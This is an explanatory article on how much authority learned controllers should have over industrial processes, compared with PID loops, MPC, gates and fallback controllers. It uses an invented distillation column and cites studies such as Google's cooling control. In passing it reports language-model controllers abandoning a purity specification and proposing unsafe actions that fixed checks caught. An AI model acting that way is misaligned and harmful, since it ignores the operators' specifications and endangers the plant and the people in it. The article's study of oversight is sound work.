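# Dividing control between learned controllers and conventional control logic in industrial plants

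## Control layers in a plant, and what it means to give a controller authority

Process control is the automatic adjustment of valves, pumps and heaters to keep an industrial plant at its intended temperatures, pressures, levels and flows. The field took shape around 1920, when large continuous plants for ammonia, oil refining and petrochemicals outgrew the practice of posting one operator at each valve, as Skogestad recounts in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (2023). Instrument makers introduced the first modern standard controllers in the 1930s, and controllers derived directly from them still run most plants. These controllers are part of conventional control logic, which covers all control whose rules and equations engineers write themselves, from a single loop to a shutdown sequence.

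A learned controller gets its behaviour from training on data or simulation. In some chemical plants, gas plants and cooling systems, one now acts on a process that conventional control logic also controls, so someone has to decide what each may change. The practice is new. *Control systems*, older guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), classes any learning system in direct control of a process as "novel" and asks for an adequate assessment of the risks.

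### An illustrative distillation column

A distillation column separates liquids that boil at different temperatures. Feed enters partway up a tall vessel containing a stack of trays. A steam-heated exchanger at the base, called the reboiler, boils the liquid. The vapour rises to a condenser at the top, which turns it back into liquid, and part of that liquid runs back down over the trays. The lighter component collects at the top and the heavier one at the base, where it leaves through an outflow valve.

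The worked examples use an imaginary column with invented numbers. A sensor reports the liquid level in the base as a percentage of its measuring range. The outflow valve holds that level at 50%, and the steam valve supplies the heat that holds the base temperature at 110 °C. The operating limit for the level is 85%. An independent trip shuts off the feed at 90%, when liquid would soon reach the lowest trays. If the outflow valve sticks shut while everything else stays steady, the level rises one percentage point a minute, so it goes from normal to the operating limit in 35 minutes and reaches the trip five minutes later. The steam valve also affects the level, because less liquid boils away when there is less steam, and more collects in the base.

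Engineers would recognise the layout. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulate a reactor feeding a ten-tray column in which the outflow from the base also controls the liquid inventory and steam controls the bottom temperature. Their plant has eight control loops, 22 alarms and 11 protective functions, and its published settings are a useful check on the invented ones.

### Loops, setpoints and layers

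A control loop consists of a sensor, a controller and an actuator, which in a process plant is usually a valve. The controller subtracts the measurement from the setpoint, the target value, and computes a valve position from the resulting error *e*. Most loops use some version of the PID controller, whose three terms are proportional, integral and derivative:

u(t) = u₀ + K·e(t) + (K/Ti)·∫e dt + K·Td·de/dt

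Here u is the valve position, u₀ its resting value, K the gain, and Ti and Td are time constants that the engineer chooses. Suppose the level loop on the column has a resting position of 40% open, K = −2, Ti = 10 minutes and no derivative term. (The gain is negative because opening the valve lowers the level.) If the level rises to 55%, e = −5, and the proportional term immediately opens the valve by 10 points, to 50%. If the level stays at 55%, the integral term opens the valve another 10 points over the next ten minutes and keeps opening it until the error is gone. The proportional controllers of the 1920s had no integral term, so they settled a little off target, and operators corrected the resting position by hand until instrument makers automated this correction. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing. Process engineers rarely use it, according to Skogestad, so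 most loops are PI controllers.

If the error persists while a valve is fully open, the integral term keeps growing to no effect. When the level later falls, the valve stays open too long because the integral takes time to shrink back. Engineers call this windup. The loops of Vyas and Mercangöz avoid it by freezing the integral whenever the valve is at its end stop and further accumulation would push it harder against that stop.

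Loops can also stand one above another. On the column, the temperature controller does not move the steam valve itself. It writes a setpoint for steam flow, and a faster inner loop moves the valve to deliver that flow. If the pressure in the steam main sags, the inner loop corrects the flow before the column cools. This arrangement, cascade control, works only if the inner loop is much the faster of the two. Let τ₁ be the response time of the outer loop and τ₂ that of the inner one. With both approximated as simple first-order lags, the combined system obeys

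τ₁τ₂s² + τ₁s + 1 = 0,

where the roots s describe how a disturbance dies away. Complex roots mean oscillation, and the roots are real only if τ₁/τ₂ is at least 4. Skogestad gives a working rule of 4 as the minimum and 10 as preferable, and warns that at a ratio of about 3 or less the loops start to resonate. Say the steam-flow loop on the column responds in 10 seconds and the temperature loop in 2 minutes, a ratio of 12. Whatever writes the temperature setpoint, whether a person, an optimiser or a neural network, should then respond no faster than about 8 minutes, and 20 would be more comfortable.

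The same rule applies to the plant as a whole. *Understand Advanced Process Control* (2016), an introduction from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes four tiers: field devices such as sensors and valves, regulatory control, advanced process control and production control. The regulatory layer holds measured variables at their setpoints. The supervisory layer above it, AIChE's third tier, chooses those setpoints. Above that, an economic optimiser may search for the most profitable operating point, and a schedule sets what the plant makes each week. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (Himmel, Matschek and colleagues, 2023) gives timescales of seconds for the regulatory layer and hours or a few days for the optimiser. *Combination of Site-Wide and Real-Time Optimization for the Control of Systems of Electrolyzers* (2024) gives days to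 weeks for scheduling, minutes to hours for the optimiser and seconds to minutes for the control layers below it. These timescales depend on the equipment. In Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant, even the regulatory loops take 8 to 33 minutes to settle after a setpoint change.

Model predictive control (MPC) is the most elaborate conventional method in the supervisory layer. It starts from an explicit model of how the process responds and searches for the sequence of moves that minimises a cost such as

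J = Σ [ q·(y − yₛ)² + r·(Δu)² ]

over a prediction horizon, say the next hour. The first term penalises distance between the predicted value y and its target yₛ, the second penalises large moves Δu, and the weights q and r set the balance. Limits enter as constraints, so on the column the search would discard any sequence that takes the predicted level above 85%. MPC applies only the first move, takes fresh measurements and solves the problem again.

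Industry has used MPC since the mid-1970s, but less widely than its prominence in research suggests. The lecture slides *Supervisory control* describe it as common in refining and petrochemicals but much rarer elsewhere than people expected around 1990. Real-time optimisers are rarer still, and manual control remains common. In many plants, a learned controller that chose setpoints would therefore take over work a person does now, and a fair comparison would include that person's record as well as an optimiser's.

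Regulatory and supervisory functions often run in the same distributed control system (DCS), the plant's network of controllers and operator screens. A learned controller usually needs more computing power than DCS hardware offers, so it runs on a separate computer and sends its commands over a data link that can fail.

### Alarms, interlocks and the safety system

Control within the normal operating limits is separate from protection at the safe limits. On the column, an alarm sounds when the level reaches 80%, which gives the operator five minutes before the operating limit if the outflow has stopped completely. The alarm itself does not change the process. An interlock is fixed logic that blocks or forces an action while a stated condition holds. One interlock on the column keeps the steam valve shut whenever the level is below 15%, so that the reboiler cannot boil dry, and releases the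 valve once the level recovers.

The 90% trip belongs to the safety instrumented system, whose sensor, logic and feed shut-off valve are separate from those used for normal control. According to HSE, interlocks reset themselves, whereas a trip should stay tripped unless the designers can justify automatic reset. Usage varies. Vyas and Mercangöz call all 11 of their protective functions interlocks, although each one latches until someone requests a reset.

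The simulator also makes the order of precedence explicit. The regulatory loop computes a command, permitted supervisory requests may modify it, active protective functions may override the result, and the valve then delivers whatever its physical condition allows. For example, a protective function can correctly command a vent to open fully, but only a fifth of the full flow passes because the vent is clogged.

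### Where learned controllers come from

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as finding a policy, a rule that maps the state of the plant to a control input, with the lowest expected total cost. For the column, the state might be the level, the tray temperatures and the feed rate, and the input the steam flow. The cost might combine steam consumption and a penalty for impure product. Training starts with a more or less random policy in a simulator. The policy chooses an input, the simulator returns the next state and the cost, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters slightly to favour choices that led to lower costs. After enough simulated days, the policy may run the column well, at least in the simulator.

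This formulation treats limits such as the 85% level probabilistically, requiring the state to stay inside its permitted set with probability at least 1 − δ at each step. With one-minute steps and δ = 0.01, a policy could meet that condition and still spend about 14 minutes a day above the limit. Common methods for learning under constraints aim to satisfy them only on average, which Bloor and colleagues consider insufficient for most engineering systems. They add that standard reinforcement learning does not by itself provide closed-loop stability or freedom from steady error, which control engineers normally expect.

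A neural network can also be trained on plant records to imitate what skilled operators did, or to reproduce the output of an MPC that is too slow to run on the plant's own hardware. Himmel and colleagues point out that old data may no longer describe the present plant, because engineers have modified it, heat exchangers have fouled, or production has moved to different conditions. Gathering new data requires experiments, which can halt production in plants with thin margins. Records also come from a plant that someone was keeping out of trouble, so a log in which the level never passed 70% contains no examples of what to do at 84%.

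A prompted language model needs no training on the plant. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, connected one to a simulated 40-stage column. Every five minutes, ordinary code puts the compositions, valve settings and feed conditions into a prompt, and the model returns two purity targets with a written rationale. Fixed rules check the targets, a rate limiter smooths them, and MPC, not the model, adjusts the valves to meet them.

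All three kinds are hard to vouch for outside the conditions in which they were trained or tested. A PI controller also does worse away from its tuning point; the fixed gains in Rosenthal's baseline did not carry over to feed rates 20% higher or lower. But anyone can work out from the equation what that controller will do at a level of 84%, including which way the valve will move. A neural network's response there depends on thousands or millions of parameters fitted to other states, and nobody can tell what it will be by inspecting them. A language model's behaviour also depends on how its prompt is worded. Rosenthal's agent abandoned the purity specification six times in one set of ten runs, and never did so after a one-line change to the prompt. Its performance also varied widely between tasks. When the column had to reach new targets away from its usual operating point, the agent's accumulated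 error in the favourable conditions was around a third of that of a tuned MPC. When the job was to hold purity steady against disturbances, its error was about ten times larger. These figures come from one simulated column and mainly one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the ratios may not hold elsewhere. The finding that a controller can be excellent at one task and poor at a similar one is more likely to hold.

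### Authority in five questions

Koelemij (2026), in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, distinguishes a controller's capability, which is how well it performs, from its authority, which is what it is allowed to do. Koelemij places the risk in authority, because a system may be dangerous if it can influence a reactor but is not necessarily dangerous just because it understands one. This distinction is a little too sharp, since bad advice can also lead an operator to make a bad move, as Koelemij grants. It is still the right place to start, because engineers can set a controller's authority even when nobody can fully characterise its capability. Koelemij treats authority as a spectrum from planning advice to direct control. The answers to five questions define it more exactly for a particular controller on a particular plant.

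A controller's authority depends partly on which variables it may write. The language-model agents of Vyas and Mercangöz may change permitted setpoints and throughput and may start standby pumps. They cannot set a valve position or alter a trip threshold because the interface has no command for either, which is a firmer barrier than an instruction in a prompt.

A controller's authority over a setpoint should specify the range within which it may move the setpoint and how fast. The range is necessary, but Vyas and Mercangöz state that setpoint limits do not guarantee a safe trajectory. In the same simulated plant, a supervisor may set the reboiler inventory anywhere from 18 to 46 kmol, and the high-level protection acts at 51.76 kmol. Liquid normally leaves the base at 26.8 kmol an hour. If the outflow stopped with the inventory at the top of its permitted range, the remaining gap would fill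 in about 13 minutes, while the level loop needs 14 minutes to settle after an ordinary setpoint change.

A controller's permission to act should specify the plant states in which it applies. A controller trained on steady operation should not control the steam valve during start-up or while a level sensor is faulty.

An operator or a gate may check each command. A gate is an automatic check that admits, alters or blocks a command before it takes effect. Gates range from a simple comparison with fixed limits to a simulation of the next half hour.

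A learned controller needs a fallback controller that is ready to take over from whatever state the plant is in, without a jump in valve position (a bumpless transfer). There should be a separate rule for who may hand control back to the learned controller. If it regains control automatically as soon as the readings look normal, the two controllers may alternate for hours.

The table lists the answers to the questions for two controllers on the example column: the existing PI level controller and a learned controller that is allowed to adjust the temperature target. The values are invented.

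| Question | PI controller for the level | Learned controller for the temperature target |
|---|---|---|
| Which variables may it write? | Position of the outflow valve | Setpoint of the base-temperature loop |
| Within what range and rate? | 0–100% open, as fast as the valve travels | 108–112 °C, at most 0.5 °C every 10 minutes |
| In which plant states? | All, including start-up | Steady running, level between 30% and 70%, no active alarm |
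| Who checks each command? | The DCS, which clips it to the valve's range | A gate in the DCS, which rejects anything outside the permitted range and rate |
| Who takes over, and who may hand back? | The operator does both | The DCS returns the setpoint to 110 °C at the permitted rate; only the operator hands back |

Neither controller can change the 90% trip. In the right-hand column, moves are ten minutes apart. The temperature loop has a two-minute time constant, so it gets five time constants to settle between moves, enough for a first-order response to be more than 99% complete.

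Plants and researchers have answered the five questions in four main ways. In the first and most cautious, the learned system stays outside the running loop and advises operators or helps engineers design and tune controllers, while people or conventional control logic make every change to the process. In the second, the learned controller sets targets and conventional loops move the valves to meet them. In the third, the learned controller moves valves directly, but only in a limited part of the plant. In the fourth, it has the most authority and controls most of the process, while a guard checks its commands and can hand the plant to a fallback controller.

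## Keeping learned systems outside the running loop

A learned system that only advises people or helps engineers design controllers is not connected to any valve or setpoint, so every controller on the plant remains predictable. If the level on the example column reaches 84%, the error is −34, the proportional term adds 68 points to the valve's resting position of 40%, and the valve opens fully. If the learned system crashes or its data link fails, the column carries on as before, so nobody has to design a handover. The learned system also cannot send the steam valve commands that conflict with those of the existing controller. Hazard studies that already allow for failed loops and operator mistakes still largely apply. Koelemij observes that most industrial AI today works as an adviser. The person who receives the advice remains the last barrier between a wrong answer and its physical consequence.

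### Advice that people or fixed rules carry out

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the closest thing to an official statement of this position. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this voluntary guidance with eight other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. Operational technology means the computers and networks that run physical equipment.

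The agencies hold humans ultimately responsible for functional safety. They advise plant owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. They suggest feeding recommendations from systems that only advise into the plant's existing change-management process, so that engineers review them like any other proposed change. Any process that uses AI should be able to revert to traditional automation or manual operation, and owners should set the thresholds for switching.

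The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system without giving it standing access to the plant network, because attackers could also use an inbound connection. The design also prevents the AI system from controlling the plant directly, since a program that only receives copies of the column's measurements cannot change the temperature setpoint. The agencies' firmest warning is about language models, which can produce plausible but false information and therefore "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They do not ban learned control, but they urge caution where AI directly influences a process and recommend points for human intervention where it updates control logic.

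Suppliers already sell systems of this kind. Emerson's *What Is AI‑Assisted Operation in Power Plants?* describes a virtual advisor that searches plant documents, flags abnormal behaviour and recommends corrective steps, while the ordinary control system runs the plant. It gives no figures on how much the product improves operators' performance.

If an adviser recognised a stuck outflow valve in the example column when the level reached 60%, the operator would have 25 minutes before the level reached the operating limit, instead of the five minutes the alarm gives.

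Software, as well as a person, can check a language model's proposals. *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (Schall, 2026) proposes a four-layer framework called Autonomous Action Execution, which confines the language model to an observing layer, the Monitor. Software turns sensor readings, trends, operating procedures and the plant's piping and instrumentation diagram into text. The model reads this text and proposes an action. Deterministic agents, which apply fixed rules and use no language model, then verify the proposal and handle its execution.

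The verification step treats the diagram as a network of connected equipment. It checks whether the named device exists and whether anything can actuate it, so a proposal to open a level sensor fails at once. It also checks that the proposal is consistent with the device's fail state (the position it takes when it loses power or air) and traces the effects downstream. Each scenario also has a list of forbidden actions.

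Schall tested the framework on five synthetic scenarios, three of them derived from the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. In a set of 43 specially written proposals, the checks caught every fault they were built to cover. In a further 50 runs, a language model made the proposals. It proposed unsafe actions in 10% to 70% of runs, and the checks again caught every invalid proposal in the covered categories.

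Those unsafe proposals are a good argument against letting the model control the valves directly. The perfect detection record is weaker evidence. Schall wrote the 43 proposals to exercise known kinds of failure, and even if all of them had been faulty and drawn at random, a clean record would be compatible with a true miss rate of almost 7%. A piping diagram also contains no flow rates or delays. Closing the column's outflow valve is usually valid but harmful at a level of 80%, and a check against the diagram may miss the difference unless someone has put that case on the forbidden list. If the execution agent acts without a person's confirmation, the model's proposals can still affect the process, and the quality of the rules matters as much as it would for any gate.

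### Learning offline, then running conventional logic

Engineers can also use learning before a controller enters service and keep the learned system out of the plant. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tests this on the Industrial Benchmark, a simulation that imitates the delays, hidden states and conflicting goals of real plants. The task was to bring an output to a target of 70 while limiting energy consumption and wear. The three inputs, Velocity, Gain and Shift, each accept commands between −1 and +1. A PID loop can steer the output with Velocity but cannot choose values for Gain and Shift.

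Gu and colleagues scored each controller by the negative of its total cost over 200 steps, where the cost of one step is

((70 − y)/10)² + 0.005·C + 0.005·F.

Here y is the output, C the consumption and F the fatigue, or wear. Scores closer to zero are better. The baseline was a PI controller with Gain and Shift fixed at 0, tuned by trying 100 pairs of gains. It scored −291.56.

The researchers then trained three reinforcement-learning algorithms from scratch, 50 times each. The best agent, trained with an algorithm called TD3, scored −204.92 by holding Gain at −1 and Shift at +1. But training was unreliable: TD3 runs either solved the task or got stuck on a bad policy, and one failed agent drove the output to 100 instead of 70. So Gu and colleagues discarded the agent, fixed Gain and Shift at the values it had found, and retuned a PI controller to work with them. The resulting hybrid runs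 only a PI equation and two constants. It scored −203.46, which matches the best agent and is 30% better than the baseline.

Reinforcement learning may not have been necessary to find the two constants, since both lie at the ends of their permitted ranges. A simple search could try the lowest, middle and highest value of each input with the same 100 pairs of gains, and would include the same combination. It would take 900 episodes of 200 steps, or 180,000 steps, compared with 1.75 million for the 50 TD3 runs. Gu and colleagues, who work for the industrial AI supplier Liveline, report no such search. Their experiment is therefore better evidence for taking the network out of the loop than for training one. With a dozen inputs and a best setting somewhere in the middle, a simple search would soon become impractical.

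Language models can do some of the engineer's design work as well. In *An LLM-Driven Workflow for Automated Process Control Strategy Generation and Tuning*, Luna Rueda, Hellgardt and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a dynamic model of a gas preheater, a vessel whose pressure and temperature affect each other. The language model wrote the code in stages, and a separate program tested whether each file ran and fitted the others, then sent back any errors to be fixed. The design controls pressure with the outlet flow and temperature with the heater, which is physically sensible. It also includes feedforward terms, which correct for a measured disturbance before it causes a control error.

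An automatic search over 55 simulations then tuned the PI gains and reduced the combined error measure by 26.5%. The baseline was the workflow's own first attempt, not an engineer's design. The average error fell by 26%, but the largest error fell by only 0.2%. The checks on the code could not establish stability, and the controller has no protection against windup. An engineer who reads the code can notice the missing protection and add it before the controller runs in a plant, which is the main advantage of doing this work offline.

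The same advantage appears in tuning. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (Shou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) used language models to retune badly set PID loops on 200 simulated processes. A simulator tested every proposal and accepted it only if the output settled, overshot its target by less than 15% and ended within 1% of it. With up to eight attempts per loop, two large commercial models succeeded in 75% to 89% of cases, depending on the model and type of process. A model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained specifically for the task, succeeded in 94% on the first attempt. When the researchers steered one of the large models towards aggressive tuning, it proposed gains that made one process overshoot by 46%, and these failed the simulator test.

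Older tuning methods may still do better than language models. *Numbers Beat Words* (Shu, Chen and Li, 2026) compared a language model with a classical procedure that makes a loop oscillate briefly and calculates gains from the result. On a single reactor loop, the classical procedure had an accumulated error of 0.106, against 0.162 for the language model. The researchers then tried four connected tanks in which each pump mainly affects the level that the other is supposed to control. Tuning each loop separately by the classical procedure scored 28.6, where lower is better, which was worse than the 22.7 from leaving the pumps alone. A language model followed by a numerical optimiser scored 12.0, while a decades-old method that fits the controller to data from one experiment scored 11.1 with the same optimiser. Shu and colleagues also found that the language model's consistent choice of structure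 owed much to an example in the prompt that resembled the answer.

All of these methods produce a PI controller, so an engineer who wants only conventional logic on the plant can choose whichever performs best in simulation. However, the results weaken the claim that learning adds much to ordinary tuning.

### What live advice asks of the operator

Live advice is partly inside the control loop. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a paper on nuclear plants, counts human operators as part of the loop because they influence the plant in real time. By that reasoning, an adviser they consult minute by minute is inside it too. Offline work differs because engineers have time to examine its implications.

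Checking advice also takes effort. Suppose that a system recommends a new temperature target for the column every ten minutes and the operator needs two minutes to check each one. Checking the 48 recommendations made in an eight-hour shift would take 96 minutes, a fifth of the shift. An operator responsible for five such columns would spend the whole shift checking. Either the system must give advice less often, which loses some of the possible gain, or the operator must check it less thoroughly. This effort was one reason Google moved its data-centre cooling from advice to direct control.

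Superficial checking is a danger because people tend to accept automated suggestions even when other information contradicts them, a tendency called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when each correction took extra effort.

Expertise reduces automation bias, but studies differ on how much. In the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker bias or none. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they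 believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The experimenters first built trust with ten correct suggestions, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, an unusually high error rate for a product in service.

Neither experiment involved control-room operators, but together they suggest that a plant should not count on a person to catch every mistake. Bye contrasts the 94% accuracy that AI engineers might quote with failure rates of around one in a million in nuclear safety. At 94%, about three of the column's 48 recommendations per shift would be wrong. An operator who accepted half of the wrong ones would make one or two bad moves per shift.

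Defenders of advisory operation can reply that limits on what the operator may enter apply to bad advice as well as to ordinary mistakes, so a wrong recommendation on the column might move the temperature target by only half a degree. Fixed checks such as Schall's are also unaffected by fatigue. CISA and its partners recommend training operators to verify AI output against other sensors or their own senses, which would also counter the loss of manual skill that they expect from heavy reliance on AI. Bye suggests what he calls a wild idea, mixing bad advice with good at random to keep operators alert. That seems sensible in a training simulator, but a live plant would need a reliable way to stop every planted error if the operator accepted it.

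Advice may also be a temporary stage. ENEOS Materials, a chemical company, used its learned controller in an advisory role for six months before letting it move valves directly. Koelemij expects economic pressure to push high-hazard industries toward direct control too, once a system consistently outperforms people at particular tasks.

### Conditions nobody anticipated

How well a controller is tuned offline depends on which conditions its designers thought to simulate. Bye warns that mistaken assumptions in AI-assisted design could leave hidden faults for operators to deal with later. *When control meets large language models* (2026) recommends retuning during operation for processes that are uncertain or change over time, where offline tuning is not enough.

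Conventional feedback can handle more surprises than this objection allows, because it responds to the error whatever the cause. Suppose scale blocks half of the column's outflow valve, and flow is proportional to the opening. The valve now needs to be 80% open instead of 40%, and the integral term will move it there without any diagnosis. If scale blocks two-thirds, the required opening is 120%, which is impossible. The level keeps rising with the valve fully open, and the remedy is to cut the feed or boil off more liquid, but the level loop can do neither. Engineers could add a rule that reduces the feed when the outflow valve has been fully open for several minutes, but someone has to think of it beforehand.

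A learned system with wider authority might find the remedy itself, and *From Detection to Action* (2026) offers some support for this. Language-model agents worked out recovery actions for faults in a mixing unit and a stirred-tank reactor, and a simulation rejected infeasible actions before execution. The agents drew on a structured record of the plant that included causes and effects, so it is unclear how they would handle an undocumented fault. The researchers consider a deterministic fallback necessary for industrial use.

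Defenders can add that a learned controller has no inherent advantage in unexpected situations, since its training data may contain nothing like them. They can also point to an earlier water-tank study, described by Shou and colleagues, in which a language model that controlled the tank directly failed to regulate it. A language model that adjusted a PID controller's gains during operation improved the normal response, but made irregular changes when a measurement drifted for a long time.

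The objection matters more when conditions change quickly. Engineers can repeat an offline study every few months as a heat exchanger fouls, but not in the 35 minutes it takes the column to reach its operating limit after an outflow valve sticks. The plant then relies on the alarm, the operator and finally the trip, which protects the column but causes a shutdown that a controller with more authority might have avoided.

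## Letting the learned controller set targets for conventional loops

At the next level of authority, the learned controller sends setpoints over a data link, so an operator no longer has to read a recommended target and type it in every ten minutes. Conventional loops move the valves to meet those setpoints. MPC and real-time optimisers have written setpoints this way for decades, so a plant that uses them already has the connection, the limits and a routine for taking a setpoint writer out of service. The language model on Rosenthal's simulated column also worked at this level, choosing purity targets.

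This arrangement is useful because each controller does the work it is good at. The fast loops on the example column keep correcting disturbances whether or not the learned controller is running, and if it crashes, they hold the last target they received. Choosing the best temperature target is slower work that depends on many things, such as feed composition and condenser load, and engineers usually settle for coarse rules. Engineers also decide in advance how far any single command can move the plant.

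### One command on the column

The learned controller on the column may set the base temperature target anywhere from 108 to 112 °C, in steps of at most 0.5 °C every ten minutes. Suppose the target is now 110.0 °C and the controller proposes 112.6 °C. Software on the learned controller's computer first clamps the proposal to the permitted range, which gives 112.0 °C, and then limits the step, which gives 110.5 °C. It sends this target to the DCS with a time stamp.

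The DCS checks the command against its own copy of the limits, because a fault on the other computer could disable the clamp. The new target must be within the allowed range and within 0.5 °C of the current target. At least ten minutes must have passed since the last change, the message must be recent, the level must be between 30% and 70%, and no alarm may be active. If any check fails, the DCS rejects the command and keeps the current target. If all of them pass and the operator has switched the temperature loop to take its target from the learned controller, the loop accepts 110.5 °C.

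The loop now has an error of half a degree, so it increases the steam flow, and the temperature settles before the next move is due. The DCS reports the target in force back to the learned controller. Without this confirmation, the controller might treat its proposed 112.6 °C as the actual target and infer from the small rise in temperature that the column barely responds to steam. If it retrains on its own records, it would then learn this false relationship. Reaching 112 °C takes four accepted commands, the last 30 minutes after the first, which leaves time to stop or reverse the increase.

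Clamping can hide a faulty target. If a software error sends the target in Fahrenheit, 110 °C arrives as 230. The clamp reduces that to 112 and the rate limit reduces it further to 110.5, so the column gradually warms to its upper limit over half an hour while every check passes. It is safer to clamp small excesses and reject large ones with a warning to the operator.

### Why the upper layer has to wait

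The ten-minute interval also keeps the two controllers from correcting the same error twice. Suppose the learned controller had no rate limit and had to raise the temperature from 110 °C to 111 °C. It first sets the loop's target to 111 °C, then every minute adds the remaining shortfall to that target. Because the loop has a two-minute time constant, the temperature reaches only 110.39 °C after one minute, so the learned controller adds the missing 0.61 °C and raises the target to 111.61 °C. A minute later it raises the target to 111.74 °C. The temperature peaks at 111.33 °C after four minutes, overshooting by a third of the intended change. Setting the target to 111 °C once would have caused no overshoot. If the learned controller applied the same rule every ten minutes, the temperature would be within 0.01 °C of 111 °C by the first adjustment, and the target would barely change.

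A trained policy can learn to allow for the lag in the loop beneath it, as MPC does with its model. But the policy's timing then depends on how engineers have tuned that loop, and the policy may start to overshoot when they retune it. A slower supervisor depends much less on that tuning.

Some decisions play out over too long a period for the learned controller to handle. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials in which a new water flow took effect within about five minutes, but a chiller could switch on or off only once in two hours, and the order in which chillers took their turn could change only every few weeks. The neural networks predicted 15 minutes ahead, which was too short to evaluate the slower choices, so the engineers used fixed rules to set the number of running chillers and left the running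 order out of the trials.

### Google's data centres

The best-known example of a learned controller moving from giving advice to choosing setpoints comes from data-centre cooling. Google (2016) reported that recommendations from neural networks had cut the energy used for cooling by 40% in a live test at one data centre. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that the recommendations would keep the data centre within its operating limits. Operators carried out the recommendations by hand and learned from them, for instance, that spreading the cooling load over more machines saved energy. However, they told the developers that the work took too much effort and supervision.

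In August 2018, Gamble and Gao announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the system now controlled cooling directly at several data centres. Every five minutes, software in the cloud took readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use, and the software picked the one predicted to use the least energy while meeting safety constraints that the operators had drawn up. The data centre's control system checked the chosen actions against its own constraints before carrying them out.

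The software also estimated its confidence in each of billions of possible actions and discarded those with low confidence. Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the site's conventional rules would take over smoothly. Google limited the system to a narrower operating range than it might have used, and accepted smaller savings.

Gamble and Gao reported that the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. They credited the growth to training data, which rose from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million. The baseline was each site's performance before AI control, so the figure could also include the effects of other changes since then. The 30% does not represent a decline from the 40% of 2016, because it is an average over several sites in a restricted range, while the 40% comes from a test at a single site.

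Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) calls the 2016 result still the industry's best-known benchmark, but warns that published savings are often not comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site could achieve. Google reports a fleet-wide power usage effectiveness of 1.09 for 2025, meaning that cooling, power distribution and other overheads add 9% to the energy the computers use. That figure depends on the design of the buildings and equipment as well as their control, so it cannot show how much the learned controller contributes.

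Other companies are at earlier stages. Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* reports on a trial, due to start in July 2026, in which AI will predict the thermal state of servers and adjust the cooling. Honeywell Technologies has tested a system for buildings at Nvidia's headquarters, but its technology chief said humans would run it for now (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell*).

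Some reviewers doubt that Google's system counts as reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) excludes it unless a public primary source shows that it was not predictive control. Luo and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, say their reinforcement-learning algorithm is similar to the one in the data centres. The label matters little for the division of authority. Software that predicts the results of candidate actions and picks the best is close to MPC with a learned model, and the checks around it would be the same under either name.

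### The commercial cooling trials

DeepMind and Google next used the method at two sites with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building controls. The learned controller cut the cooling plant's energy use by 9% at a university, where the plant served several buildings, and by 13% at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

These figures are smaller than Google's and better supported. The learned controller and Trane's rule-based one ran the plant on alternate days for three months. Luo and colleagues dropped the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. Trane's rules were also a fair baseline, since engineers had tuned them while preparing the sites. Savings were largest in cool weather at low load. On hot days the machines ran near full capacity, which left little to optimise. At one site the cumulative savings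 rose during the trial, and Luo and colleagues suggest that software fixes and autumn weather may have contributed, along with better learning. Google's rise from 12% to 30% may not be due to learning alone either.

At one of the sites, the controller's 12 outputs comprised seven setpoints, such as the water temperature of each chiller, and five counts of running machines. Every five minutes it generated up to 100,000 permitted combinations and had one minute to choose. Ten neural networks, trained from different random starting points, predicted the energy use and 24 measurements with limits on them. For a measurement with an upper limit u, a combination survived only if

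μ + σ ≤ u,

where μ is the mean of the ten predictions and σ their standard deviation. With a limit of 45 °F (about 7 °C) on the supply water, a prediction of 44.5 °F passes if the networks differ by 0.3 °F and fails if they differ by 0.8 °F. Uncertainty thus shrinks the permitted range by itself. The controller then usually took the survivor with the lowest value of predicted energy plus its standard deviation. In 5% of cycles, about 14 times a day, it instead favoured a promising combination whose effect was uncertain, in order to learn from it.

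The learned controller needed these small experiments because it could learn little from the plant's past records. The conventional rules had made nearly the same choices in the same conditions for months, so networks trained on those records predicted energy use from the weather and load without taking the controller's actions into account. The team tested for this by changing one action at a time and comparing the prediction with what cooling engineers expected. They then trained only on data from days when the learned controller was in control, although the records from conventional control were about ten times larger.

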